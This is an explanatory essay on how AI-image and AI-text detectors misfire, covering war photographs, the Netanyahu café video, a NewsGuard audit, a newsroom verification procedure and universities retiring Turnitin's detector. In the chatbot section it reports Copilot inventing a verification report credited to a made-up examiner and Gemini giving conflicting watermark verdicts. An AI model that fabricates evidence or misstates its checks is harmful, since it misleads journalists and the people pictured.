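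Detector companies describe the same weakness. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a NewsGuard audit, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) asked several companies about their detectors' errors. ScamAI co-founder Dennis Ng said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT chief executive Rawad Baroud blamed resizing and compression, along with the unusual lighting, high contrast and blur common in pictures from war zones. The companies have an interest in blaming the pictures, but photographers at the site of an air strike have little control over the lighting.

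Poor image quality can also make a detector rate a fake as real. When the WITNESS researchers tested several detectors in February 2024, one recognised a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon but rated a cropped and rescaled part of it as real. More than half of their screenshots of AI avatars promoting a military coup in West Africa were also rated as not AI-generated. A newsroom therefore can't correct for compression just by giving less weight to flags.

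Other images are flagged because they contain real traces of AI. Many phones use AI to adjust the light, sharpen detail or blur the background, so a photograph of a real event can contain AI processing. Ng said ScamAI's model classifies a real image as AI-manipulated if it detects an AI filter. David Lissmyr, the founder of Sightengine, said its basic model should flag only images that are wholly AI-generated or heavily edited. Either rule is defensible, but a reader who sees "AI" in a screenshot can't tell which one the company chose. Meta had a similar problem with its "Made with AI" label.

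A detector's percentage score is as ambiguous for a picture as for an essay. According to CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a reporter who sees a photograph rated 30% artificial might dismiss it as fake when someone had only used AI software to correct its colors.

### The photograph of a burned body

In October 2023, shortly after Hamas attacked Israel, the official accounts of Israel and of its prime minister's office posted a photograph that they described as the burned body of a baby. The American commentator Ben Shapiro shared it. Jackson Hinkle, who had more than half a million followers on Twitter, then posted a screenshot in which AI or Not, a free detector, classified the photograph as AI-generated. The claim spread widely as evidence that Israel was publishing fakes. According to *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (The New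 York Times, 2023), one post with such a screenshot drew more than 21 million views before it disappeared.

404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reports that AI or Not flagged the photograph again when a 404 Media reporter tested it. Four other detectors rated it as not AI-generated, and AI or Not rated the two other photographs in the same Israeli post as real.

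Farid ran the picture through his own classifiers, which rated it as real, and also examined it himself. A table leg and a screw had the straight, regular shapes that image generators of the time usually got wrong. The shadows of a man's fingers, a white sheet and what looked like a gurney were all consistent with a light from above. He found no sign that AI had made any part of the picture. Such clues become outdated quickly, because newer generators draw straight lines and shadows much better than those of 2023 did.

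Farid told 404 Media that a coroner would have to judge whether the photograph showed a baby, and that he couldn't tell when it was taken. A detector tests only the photograph, so it can't show whether a real photograph has a false caption. Poynter (2023) reported that most of the images and videos that fact-checkers had debunked in that war were real footage from other places or earlier conflicts.

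AI or Not later posted a correction on X, changing the result to "inconclusive". The company said that someone had compressed the image and altered it to hide identifying details, and that it had refined its detector. Its chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told The New York Times that the company had asked itself whether it was causing "more confusion, more chaos" and had decided to keep the service running.

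The correction was honest, but it came after millions of people had seen the flag. The company's website already warned that results might be inaccurate, but a cropped screenshot doesn't include that warning. If compression made the result unreliable, the detector should have returned "inconclusive". A company that offers a free public detector during a war can expect people to use its flags as propaganda, and it owes the people in the pictures a detector that can return an uncertain result.

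A Community Note, a crowdsourced note on X, wrongly described a graphic image from the war as AI-generated and then disappeared. Another online detector rated a photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed in Gaza 52% likely to be artificial, a score that either side of an argument could cite. ISD, which studies online extremism and disinformation, found social media users relying on free detectors and debating details such as the color of blood. Farid called the result "a second level of disinformation".

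### The café video

A similar dispute arose in March 2026, when rumors spread that an Iranian strike had killed Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. It was the second week of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, counts 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. People claimed that a blurry still from Netanyahu's video press briefing on 12 March showed six fingers on one hand, but the apparent extra finger was the bulge of his palm.

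On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee at the Sataf café in Jerusalem, joking about his death and showing five fingers on each hand. Users responded with a result from the detector Hive, which had rated the clip 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Some presented this as proof that Netanyahu was dead.

The detector's score could not show that the prime minister had died. That conclusion required the flag to be correct, AI to have generated his likeness and not just adjusted the picture, and his death to be the only possible reason for generating it. A busy or injured politician might also fake a video.

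Several checks supported the video. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero, a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared the video with footage that the café's designers had posted in September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the sound or the picture. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from their analysis but established that a screen on the counter showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as skeptics had claimed.

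The Indian fact-checking site BOOM sent the clip to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* that all three found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some of their tools flagged oddities around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the blurred background and smooth skin probably came from a phone's portrait mode. NewsGuard similarly suspected that a filter or light edit had triggered Hive's detector. Hive didn't answer NewsGuard's questions.

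The specialists' tools also produced false alarms, but unlike the people sharing the Hive screenshot, the specialists looked for an ordinary cause of each one before drawing a conclusion.

Grok, X's built-in chatbot, labeled the café video a deepfake, as it had the press briefing. Community Notes repeated unfounded doubts. When Netanyahu posted another video, of himself greeting people outdoors, viewers noticed that his ring vanished in some frames, probably because of compression, and took this as further proof. Chowdhury describes a loop in which people's suspicions prompted automated verdicts, which then strengthened the suspicions.

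People had some reason to be suspicious. Researchers at the Citizen Lab had found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. One of them, Alberto Fittarelli, says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) that the risk "cuts both ways". A government that benefits from fakes makes its own genuine videos harder to believe.

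### NewsGuard's audit of five detectors

Single cases can't show how often detectors flag real news pictures. In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard tested five tools on 15 authentic images of the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, The Guardian and Google Earth. It also had ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok make two altered versions of each image. For the light edit, NewsGuard asked for better lighting and a blurred background. The heavy edit changed the image's meaning, for example by adding a missile strike to a picture of a ship. NewsGuard counted any score of 50% or more as a flag.

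| Detector | Real images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily edited images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 (20%) | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 (7%) | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 27% | Unclear |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 27% | 33% |

(NewsGuard's figure for Hive on heavily edited images contradicts itself. It reports nine of 15, which is 60%, but gives the rate as 73.33%, which would be 11.)

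The tools made 10 wrong flags in 75 checks on real images, or 13.3%. That average doesn't represent any single tool, because ScamAI and ZeroGPT made nine of the ten errors. The samples are also small, so a detector with no errors in 15 images could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence, and ScamAI's actual rate could be between about 16% and 68%. The gap between ScamAI and the two tools with no errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI or Not's single error is not enough to rank it below those two.

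For a news editor, the most important difference is between a real picture that someone has brightened and one that someone has falsified, but most of the detectors barely distinguish the two. Sightengine flagged five of the falsified images and about four of the touched-up ones. AI or Not flagged all 15 falsified images but also 13 of the touched-up ones, and ScamAI flagged more touched-up images than falsified ones. Only Hive seems to have flagged clearly more falsified images than touched-up ones.

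Hive's result on the café video is consistent with the audit. Hive flagged none of the untouched photographs but about four of the 15 with improved lighting and a blurred background, and Netanyahu's video also had a blurred background. The comparison is loose because the audit used still images, but it suggests that Hive's lack of errors on untouched photographs is a poor reason to trust its score on the video.

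People who want to discredit a picture can also try one detector after another until one flags it. ScamAI flagged six of the 15 real images and the other four tools made four more wrong flags between them, so someone who used all five would have found a flag for between six and ten of the real images. The tools disagreed on 35 of the full set of 45 images.

The New York Times ran a larger test, with more than 1,000 scans of images, video and audio, in which detectors recognised real images better than fakes. In *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, Thompson reports that most of them missed AI edits to real pictures. These results are closer to NewsGuard's results for Sightengine than to those for ScamAI, so an editor needs to know how a particular tool behaves before interpreting its result.

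### False forensic evidence

Some accusers present technical-looking analysis that proves nothing. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes two cases involving photographs from Tehran.

After a strike on Niloofar Square on 1 March 2026, Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for a state-affiliated Iranian news agency, and newspapers including The Guardian published the pictures. An X user who claimed to work in visual effects then posted colored "heatmaps" of the pictures, along with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, as evidence that AI had very likely generated them all.

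The heatmaps themselves appear to be fabricated. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who works on image verification, said that detectors for AI-generated images typically judge the whole image, whereas these maps singled out patches. İlke Demir, who runs a company that traces the origins of content, said that the legend, "Low / High / Map", made no sense and believed that AI had generated the heatmaps.

Kouchari posted his original and edited versions side by side. They showed the same three people in the same positions, but he had heavily processed the published version. He predicted in the caption that even the raw photographs would not persuade his accusers, and he later deleted the post.

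The other case involved a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran after Mojtaba Khamenei became Supreme Leader. An account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed the photograph was fabricated, in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views. The account relied on error level analysis, which resaves a compressed picture and maps where the pixels change most. But it had analyzed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the photograph. Screenshots add compression marks that are unrelated to whether the original is authentic.

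The same account also posted a "normal map", a graphics technique for simulating light on 3D surfaces, which can't detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this kind of display "forensic cosplay". The Times replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression, but some in the Iranian diaspora already believed the claim.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. In January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking calm during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong crying. Reporters at The Intercept uploaded both versions to Google's chatbot, Gemini, and asked whether the picture carried Google's SynthID watermark.

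The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) sets out three conflicting answers:

- Gemini first reported that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the White House version. The Intercept published this.
- A few hours later, after Google said it could not reproduce the result, Gemini called the same picture "an authentic photograph" and didn't mention SynthID. It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic.
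- Less than an hour after that, it reported that a SynthID check showed the picture was not made with Google's AI.

Google never explained the discrepancy. Either the first check falsely detected a watermark or the third missed one, and outsiders had no other easy way to test the file. The Intercept hadn't saved the exact wording of its first prompt, which made the result harder to reproduce. The reporters had better evidence that someone had doctored the picture. Noem's version showed a different face, and Levy Armstrong's attorney, who was at the arrest, said she had not been crying. The White House didn't dispute it, and a spokesperson said "the memes will continue".

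Part of the problem is how Gemini answers. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, the chatbot checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to respond. One reply can therefore mix the watermark result with a language model's guess, and users can't always tell them apart.

In July 2026 fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) also found that when a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini kept repeating the SynthID result for the first. Anyone who checked a known fake and then a real photograph could have received a false match for the photograph. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

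Chatbots without a watermark check also do badly. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbot models ten published photographs by photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers had the location, date and photographer all correct. Every model called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

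The models usually described a picture in words and then searched the web for the description, while a reverse image search looks for matching pixels. GPT-5 judged a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza to be AI-generated because it couldn't find the picture in any reputable outlet. Microsoft's Copilot invented a verification report on a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar, which it attributed to a "John Smith" in Moscow.

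Chatbots also mistake fake images for real ones. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) describes a fabricated photograph that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's AI search mode told users it was real, although Google's image generator had made it.

The models in those tests are out of date, and the best chatbots have since become good judges of AI text, but they were still making errors with pictures in 2026. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models gave it misinformation about fake content. In October, Gemini described an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace on a golf course as a real photograph of the two men to which someone had added Grimace.

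### Checking for a watermark directly

The golf picture appeared in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026), which covers a website that Google opened on 7 October. Anyone can upload an image or video there and check it for SynthID without asking a chatbot to interpret the result. The site detects only content made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

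Detectors can expose fake images quickly, but they can also miss them. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* reports that SynthID helped debunk a viral image of US senator Mitch McConnell. In July 2026 Meta previewed a detector for images from its own generator. Vyas and Davis (2026) found that it failed to recognise some of those images after cropping, in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*.

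A match can also be disputed. Two weeks after the website opened, Full Fact reported that Google's SynthID detector had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The posters may not have known about every edit to their pictures, so their denials don't prove that all five matches were wrong. But an accusation of fakery can do a politician lasting damage, so even a watermark match needs a second check before a newspaper prints it.

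### A procedure for newsrooms

A newsroom can avoid most of these errors by checking a disputed picture in this order:

1. Trace the picture to the person who made it.
2. Get the original file.
3. Find other views of the same scene.
4. Read any provenance signals.
5. Run several detectors, chosen in advance.
6. Report what each check supports, and no more.

The WITNESS researchers call detectors a possible starting point, but there is a good reason to leave them until later. In a University of Mississippi experiment described in CJR's 2025 guide, journalists sometimes relied too much on a detector when its result matched their first instinct or when their other checks were inconclusive. The result could also change how they saw evidence they had already examined.

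A reverse image search can find where a picture was published and who took it, as it did for an Associated Press photograph of floods in Valencia that the Tow Center used in its test. For a picture from social media, the reporter has to find the first person who posted it and ask where they were standing. The source's reputation helps, but it isn't proof. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies images, told BOOM that proving a video fake takes much more evidence if it comes from an official government account than from a random TikTok user. But the altered picture of Levy Armstrong came from an official White House account.

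Running the detector on the unedited original avoids many causes of wrong flags, because nobody has compressed, cropped or filtered the file. A reporter can also ask for the frames taken just before and after it. Comparing the original with the published version, as Kouchari did, shows what the editing changed.

The newsroom should then record the file's hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. If someone later brightens a face or changes even one pixel, the file's hash will no longer match the recorded one. Poynter describes archives and human rights investigators using such methods to preserve evidence. Like a signature, a hash doesn't show that the picture was genuine when the hash was recorded.

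It helps to check images before anyone complains. GIJN warns in a guide for reporters that fact-checking can take hours or days, while generating a fake takes minutes. Human rights groups now ask WITNESS's experts to confirm that sensitive footage is real before the groups publish it, because they expect opponents to claim it is AI-generated.

**Other views of the scene** are often the best evidence because they don't depend on the pixels of the disputed picture. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, recorded the scene in Niloofar Square from a different position seconds after Kouchari. A determined skeptic could allege that they colluded, since both worked for the same photo agency, but a forger would have had to make every person and object match from both angles. In Gaza in 2023, several organisations filmed a hospital director's news conference that some people dismissed as AI-generated.

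Other pictures of the same scene can also expose a fake. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* describes how Reuters took an image said to show Renee Good moments before an immigration officer killed her in Minneapolis and compared it with verified pictures of the scene. Her position in the car, her expression and the background didn't match.

Some Sony and Leica cameras can sign a record of when and how they took a picture, and the ProofMode app does something similar on phones. For suspected fakes, a reporter can try the SynthID website and OpenAI's public checker, but finding nothing doesn't settle whether an image is real. Newsrooms also need to check a signed record before publishing it, because a phone's serial number or location could identify a source who is in danger.

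Reporters who use several detectors should choose the tools and the rule for combining their results before they see any scores, or they may stop at the first answer they like. By NewsGuard's figures, a newsroom that acted on any flag from the five tools would have doubted between six and ten of the 15 real images, while one that required flags from three tools would have doubted at most one. Only three of the tools flagged any real image, and one of those three, AI or Not, flagged just one.

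The majority rule would still have caught at least 11 of the 15 falsified images, but it would also have flagged at least nine of the images with better lighting and a blurred background. A majority of flags is therefore a reason to go back to the photographer and ask about editing. Because the test included only 15 untouched photographs, the rule's true error rate on such photographs could be as high as about 28%.

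The Intercept's difficulties show why reporters should save the file, the date, the settings and the full result for each check. Uploading a picture to a free detector may give the detector's maker a copy, and the WITNESS researchers advise first considering the safety of the people pictured.

They also recommend that a published finding name the tools, explain their known limits and interpret the scores for the reader. The table gives examples of such wording.

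| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| One detector gives a score of 97% | "One detector rated the video as likely AI-generated. Other checks support its authenticity" | "Software proves the video is fake" |
| A watermark check finds a match | "An AI tool probably created or edited at least part of the picture" | "The event never happened" |
| A watermark check finds nothing | "We found no watermark from the companies that this tool covers" | "The photograph is real" |
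| Experts find no sign of AI | "Three teams found no significant evidence of AI manipulation" | "The caption is true" |
| Another photographer's picture matches | "A second photographer recorded the same scene" | "We know who was responsible" |

Even careful wording may not protect the person accused. In January 2024, a recording appeared to capture the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland making racist and antisemitic remarks. He denied it, and several local outlets reported that the clip was unverified. Their coverage, which included interviews with parents, still spread the allegation, and he received death threats. Two forensic experts and FBI consultants later established that a disgruntled employee had cloned his voice with AI. The reporters had no reliable tool that could have cleared him in time, but they could have waited to publish until they knew where the recording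 came from.

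## Correcting, switching off and retiring a detector

AI or Not changed its result for one disputed photograph and kept its detector running. When a detector continues to make serious errors, its maker or the institution using it has to deal with the tool itself. There are five main options.

| Response | What changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Retune | The threshold or the model | Tests show what causes the errors and that the new version fixes them |
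| Relabel | The wording of the result | The detector reads its signal correctly, but people draw the wrong conclusion from the words |
| Restrict | Who may use the detector, or on what | It works for some texts or users and not for others |
| Suspend | Nobody uses it during an investigation | Errors appear and nobody yet knows their cause or number |
| Retire | Nobody uses it again | No setting keeps the errors within the limit, or nobody will maintain and test the tool |

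Turnitin adjusted its detector in May 2023, when it was wrongly flagging the first and last sentences of documents too often. That December, a bug let the detector score documents that were too short, which would have justified suspending those scores until the company fixed it.

A university can work out in advance when its detector is no longer good enough. Suppose it wants at least a share P of its flags to be right. With b, d and f as before, the precision formula gives the lowest detection rate that meets this target:

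d ≥ f × P/(1 − P) × (1 − b)/b

Suppose the target is that AI wrote at least 90% of the essays a detector flags, and the detector has the 0.51% false positive rate in Turnitin's white paper. If AI wrote 10% of all the essays, the detector has to catch at least 41% of the AI-written ones. If AI wrote 2%, it would have to catch 225% of them, so no detector with that false positive rate could meet the target.

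A detector can therefore fail because it misses too much AI text, even if it flags no more honest writers than before. Mount Royal University cites a 2024 test by Perkins and colleagues in which Turnitin caught 50% of unmodified AI text, but only 7.9% after simple changes such as added spelling errors. At a base rate of 10%, a detection rate of 50% would meet the target, but 7.9% would fall far short. Turnitin has updated its model several times since, so a university would need newer figures before acting on these results.

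### AI Writing Check and the model behind it

On 25 January 2023, six days before OpenAI released its classifier, two American education nonprofits, Quill.org and CommonLit, opened a free website called AI Writing Check. Teachers could paste in a passage to see whether a student or a computer had probably written it, and the site could process 100,000 essays a day. In *Quill.org and CommonLit Launch AI Writing Check Site*, Quill's director, Gault (2023), called it a stopgap, put its accuracy at 80% to 90%, and warned that such tools sometimes mistake student writing for AI writing and AI writing for student writing.

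The accuracy figure does not show how many honest students the site would flag. If the site was equally accurate on human and AI text, it wrongly flagged between 10% and 20% of human essays. If it checked 100,000 essays in a day and AI wrote 10,000 of them, it would wrongly flag 9,000 to 18,000 human essays, and at most half of all its flags would be correct.

Quill and CommonLit took the site down that August and explained the decision publicly. Teachers could use it without an account, so the nonprofits had no list of people to notify. A teacher who had penalised a student in the spring might never have learned of the closure.

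The nonprofits used a model built by OpenAI. Klein (2023), in *Can Digital Tools Detect ChatGPT-Inspired Cheating?*, describes their site as essentially a teachers' version of the GPT-2 Output Detector, which OpenAI published in 2019. OpenAI made the detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, on text from the largest GPT-2 model. The detector comes in a base and a large size, and the launch announcement does not specify which one the site used.

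The detector remained available after the site closed. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, still listed the large version on its *openai-community* page in May 2026, and Microsoft's *roberta-base-openai-detector* page offered the base version in March 2026. The base model's licence, shown in Hugging Face's *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*, lets anyone copy and redistribute the model, so OpenAI cannot recall the copies. OpenAI could withdraw its 2023 classifier in a day because that classifier ran on OpenAI's own servers.

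People still recommend the old model to teachers, although it wrongly flagged most of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' tests. In June 2026 the tool directory SimilarLabs described the base version as accurate enough for academic integrity screening. In April 2026 another directory's entry, *AI Writing Check*, presented the closed website as a working public resource and wrongly described its model as trained on text from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

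A second maker, Writefull, which sells writing software to researchers, replaced its detector with a notice titled *GPT Detector* that explained the tool's retirement. The company wrote that it did not want to offer a tool that no longer worked as intended. It gave an email address for questions but no advice about results that people already had. It also claimed that all detectors become less accurate as AI improves, which goes too far, since the best commercial detectors now make far fewer errors than the typical tools of 2023. Writefull would have given its users a better reason for the retirement by publishing its own error rates.

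### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and photographers soon found it on their own work. Eric Paré, who photographs trails of light on the salt flats of Bolivia, had his pictures labelled although he had also posted a photograph of his camera's screen showing the original shot. He had used an AI program only to reduce graininess, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go*.

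The cause appears to have been metadata. Some editing programs write a record into the file when a user applies an AI tool, and Meta's systems checked for that record. They gave the same label to AI-generated pictures and to photos with minor AI edits. PetaPixel's reporter removed a speck of dust with Photoshop's Generative Fill tool, and Instagram labeled the photo. When the reporter pasted the image into a new document, which did not carry over the record, the label did not appear. Photoshop's older Content-Aware Fill tool could remove an object without triggering the label.

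Paré's label was a disputed flag, because the metadata correctly recorded an AI tool but "Made with AI" greatly overstated what the tool had done. The label on pictures by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, looks more like a wrong flag. Souza said he had used no AI on them and suspected that a change in how Adobe's software saved JPEG files had triggered the label, according to heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*. The label later disappeared from his pictures.

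On 1 July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" and let people click it for more information. It conceded that its labels had not always matched people's expectations. PetaPixel objected in *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) that Meta would still place a greater burden on photographers who used Photoshop than on people whose image generators left no metadata.

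Meta controls how its labels appear, so it could change old ones as well as new ones. Meta wrote in *Labeling AI Content* that the labels it had added since May "are now displayed as 'AI Info'". A school cannot change a detector report that a teacher has saved or printed.

The new name relied on people clicking for an explanation, and very few did. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram users saw the label more than a trillion times and clicked it or otherwise interacted with it about 60 million times, or roughly six times per 100,000 views.

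Meta has since begun to label pictures created by AI differently from those only modified by it. According to a help page from early 2026, Meta puts "AI info" on a post if the metadata indicates that AI created the content. If the metadata indicates only that AI modified it, the information appears in the post's options menu. This addresses the photographers' complaint, but it works only if the metadata is correct and Meta reads it correctly. In September, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), summarising a report in The Verge, described users whose photos had received the label after they removed a background in the design program Canva. Nobody outside Meta had established the cause.

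A wrong label has had more serious consequences since 2 December 2026, when Meta extended its labeling requirement from realistic AI video and audio to realistic images. If Meta's systems detect an unlabeled item, it limits the post's reach, and it stops recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Pictures with minimal edits are exempt. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes Instagram's admission that its systems "may not always get this right".

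Meta notifies the person who posted the item, while schools have sometimes penalized students without notifying them first. The poster can then ask for a review or declare that AI made the content. A photographer with a real picture should ask for a review, but if reviews are slow, falsely declaring that AI made the picture may be the quickest way to get an audience back.

### Universities that switched off Turnitin's detector

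Some universities have no past verdicts to worry about because they opted out of a detector before it launched. Before Turnitin released its AI detector in April 2023, Colorado State University joined others in asking the company to leave them out, partly because Turnitin had not explained how the tool reached its results (Colorado State University, *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*).

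Vanderbilt University received Turnitin's AI detector with less than 24 hours' notice and, at first, no way to turn it off. It disabled the tool in August 2023, after several months of testing it and meeting with Turnitin. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), staff cited the risk to non-native English writers and complained that Turnitin had disclosed almost nothing about its method. They also calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have produced about 750 wrong flags on the 75,000 papers submitted in 2022. Nobody had run the detector on those papers, but the estimate is reasonable for that rate because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so students had written nearly all of the papers themselves.

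The University of Waterloo, in Canada, consulted its associate deans and several committees before deciding to drop the detector. When its technology staff tested the tool, it rated human writing as 100% AI-generated more than once. The university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* does not say how many texts the staff tested, so it does not establish an error rate. The university also judged the tool too expensive for what it offered. It claimed, based largely on studies from 2023 and 2024, that no product on the market could identify AI text effectively.

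Curtin University, in Western Australia, instead presented the change as a way to build trust and improve assessment. Its later guide for teachers is based on the premise that AI use "cannot be reliably detected or prohibited in unsupervised settings". The University of Cape Town dropped the detector after a senate committee endorsed a new framework on AI in education, according to Nozulela (2025), in *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin’s AI Score*.

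Washington State University cancelled its contract for the detector in February 2026. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo from the vice provost to instructors, points out that several similar universities had already banned such tools from misconduct cases, and then gives three further reasons:

- The detector wrongly flags human writing, possibly more often for neurodivergent students and those with English as a second language.
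- Wrong flags can lead to misconduct cases, and students were expressing growing distress and anger over accusations.
- Only instructors see the result, so a student cannot raise a problem before the instructor does.

To illustrate the first reason, Davis wrote that Turnitin had analyzed 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024, and that a 1% error rate would mean almost 1,485 wrong flags. That figure is simply 1% of the total, not a count of students whom the university found to be innocent. It would be right only if students had written all of the assessments without AI, which is much less likely for 2024 than for Vanderbilt's papers from 2022. If AI had contributed to 15% of them, a 1% rate would give about 1,260 wrong flags, and the 0.51% rate in Turnitin's white paper would give about 640.

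Hearing board cases support the second reason. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the cases about AI use ended in "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. Davis did not give the number of cases. This does not mean that a third of the students were innocent, since a board also has to clear a guilty student if the charge is not proven. But the university already prohibited relying on a detector alone, so the rule protected students at the hearing without preventing the accusation.

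| University | Announcement | Detector off | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt University | 16 August 2023 | August 2023 | Little or none |
| University of Waterloo | 5 May 2025 | September 2025 | About four months |
| University of Cape Town | July 2025 | 1 October 2025 | About two months |
| Curtin University | By 4 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Nearly four months |
| Washington State University | 11 February 2026 | February 2026 | Little or none |

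Others have kept the detector but restricted its use. The University of Melbourne advises staff to consider using it only on texts of more than 300 words and monitors research on its accuracy, according to the university's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*.

### What teachers lose

In a post on the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, Washington State instructors complained that nobody had warned them or consulted the senate before the mid-semester cancellation. The senate replied that the timing was due to the subscription's renewal date, and acknowledged that faculty would have benefited from more warning.

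The post also argued that Davis had justified the cancellation largely by a misuse that the university already banned, and that some instructors had used a flag as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's earlier work or look for firmer evidence. It questioned how the university had measured students' distress and what it would offer in the detector's place. The post treated the memo as a ban on all detection software, but Davis had written that the university did not "endorse" any detection tool and would not accept one as the sole evidence. An instructor could reasonably have been unsure whether using one was still allowed.

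The case for keeping a good detector is that teachers do badly without one. If readers as inaccurate as the people in Russell and colleagues' study who didn't use AI judged 1,000 essays, 150 of them written by AI, they would flag about 86 of the AI essays and 442 of the human ones. Only 16% of their flags would be right, compared with 15% if they picked essays at random. A detector with an 85% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 128 of the AI essays and 9 of the human ones.

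Teachers do not accuse half the class, so 442 is far too high a forecast. The problem is which students they accuse. Vanderbilt advised its instructors to check whether an essay matched the student's earlier style and level, but a student who has improved or had help from a tutor can fail that comparison without having cheated.

An instructor who still wants a detection score can paste essays into a free website, which may be running the 2019 model. Vanderbilt and Washington State warned about the privacy risks of sending student work to outside detectors, and Dalhousie University, in Canada, prohibits it under its privacy rules. A university that cancels its detector without prohibiting outside ones may end up with worse detectors in use than before.

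This objection is strong against a university that turns the detector off and changes nothing else. It is weaker where teachers move important work into supervised settings or ask everyone for drafts, because fewer decisions then depend on guessing who wrote a text. Students can also contest a teacher's hunch more easily than a report reading "100%". None of the universities appears to have published the number of accusations, or the share that failed, from before and after it turned the detector off. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether honest students were better off.

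### Past findings

No maker or university described here appears to have announced a general review of findings based on a detector it later withdrew. Vanderbilt, Waterloo and Washington State explained in detail why they distrusted the tool, but discussed only future cases. At Washington State, this excluded anyone who had accepted a penalty without a hearing.

Some penalties never became formal findings, so a review of misconduct files would miss them. The Hawk's *University removes AI detection feature from Turnitin* describes a student at Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia whose professor made her rewrite a flagged essay, although she insisted she had not used AI.

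The FBI's review of its hair comparison testimony is a precedent for rechecking past cases. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and testified about whether a hair from a crime scene could have come from the defendant. After DNA tests cleared several convicted men, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed in 2012 to review old cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. In April 2015 they reported that examiners had overstated the evidence in 257 of the 268 trials reviewed by then in which the testimony counted against the defendant. The government agreed to notify the people affected and, in federal cases, not to argue that their challenges came too late.

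The reviewers read transcripts and asked whether the examiner had claimed more than a hair comparison could support, so they did not have to decide who was guilty. A university could review its case files in the same way, checking whether a panel treated Turnitin's percentage as the probability of cheating, ignored drafts, or had no evidence besides the flag. It could do this years later without knowing who wrote the essay.

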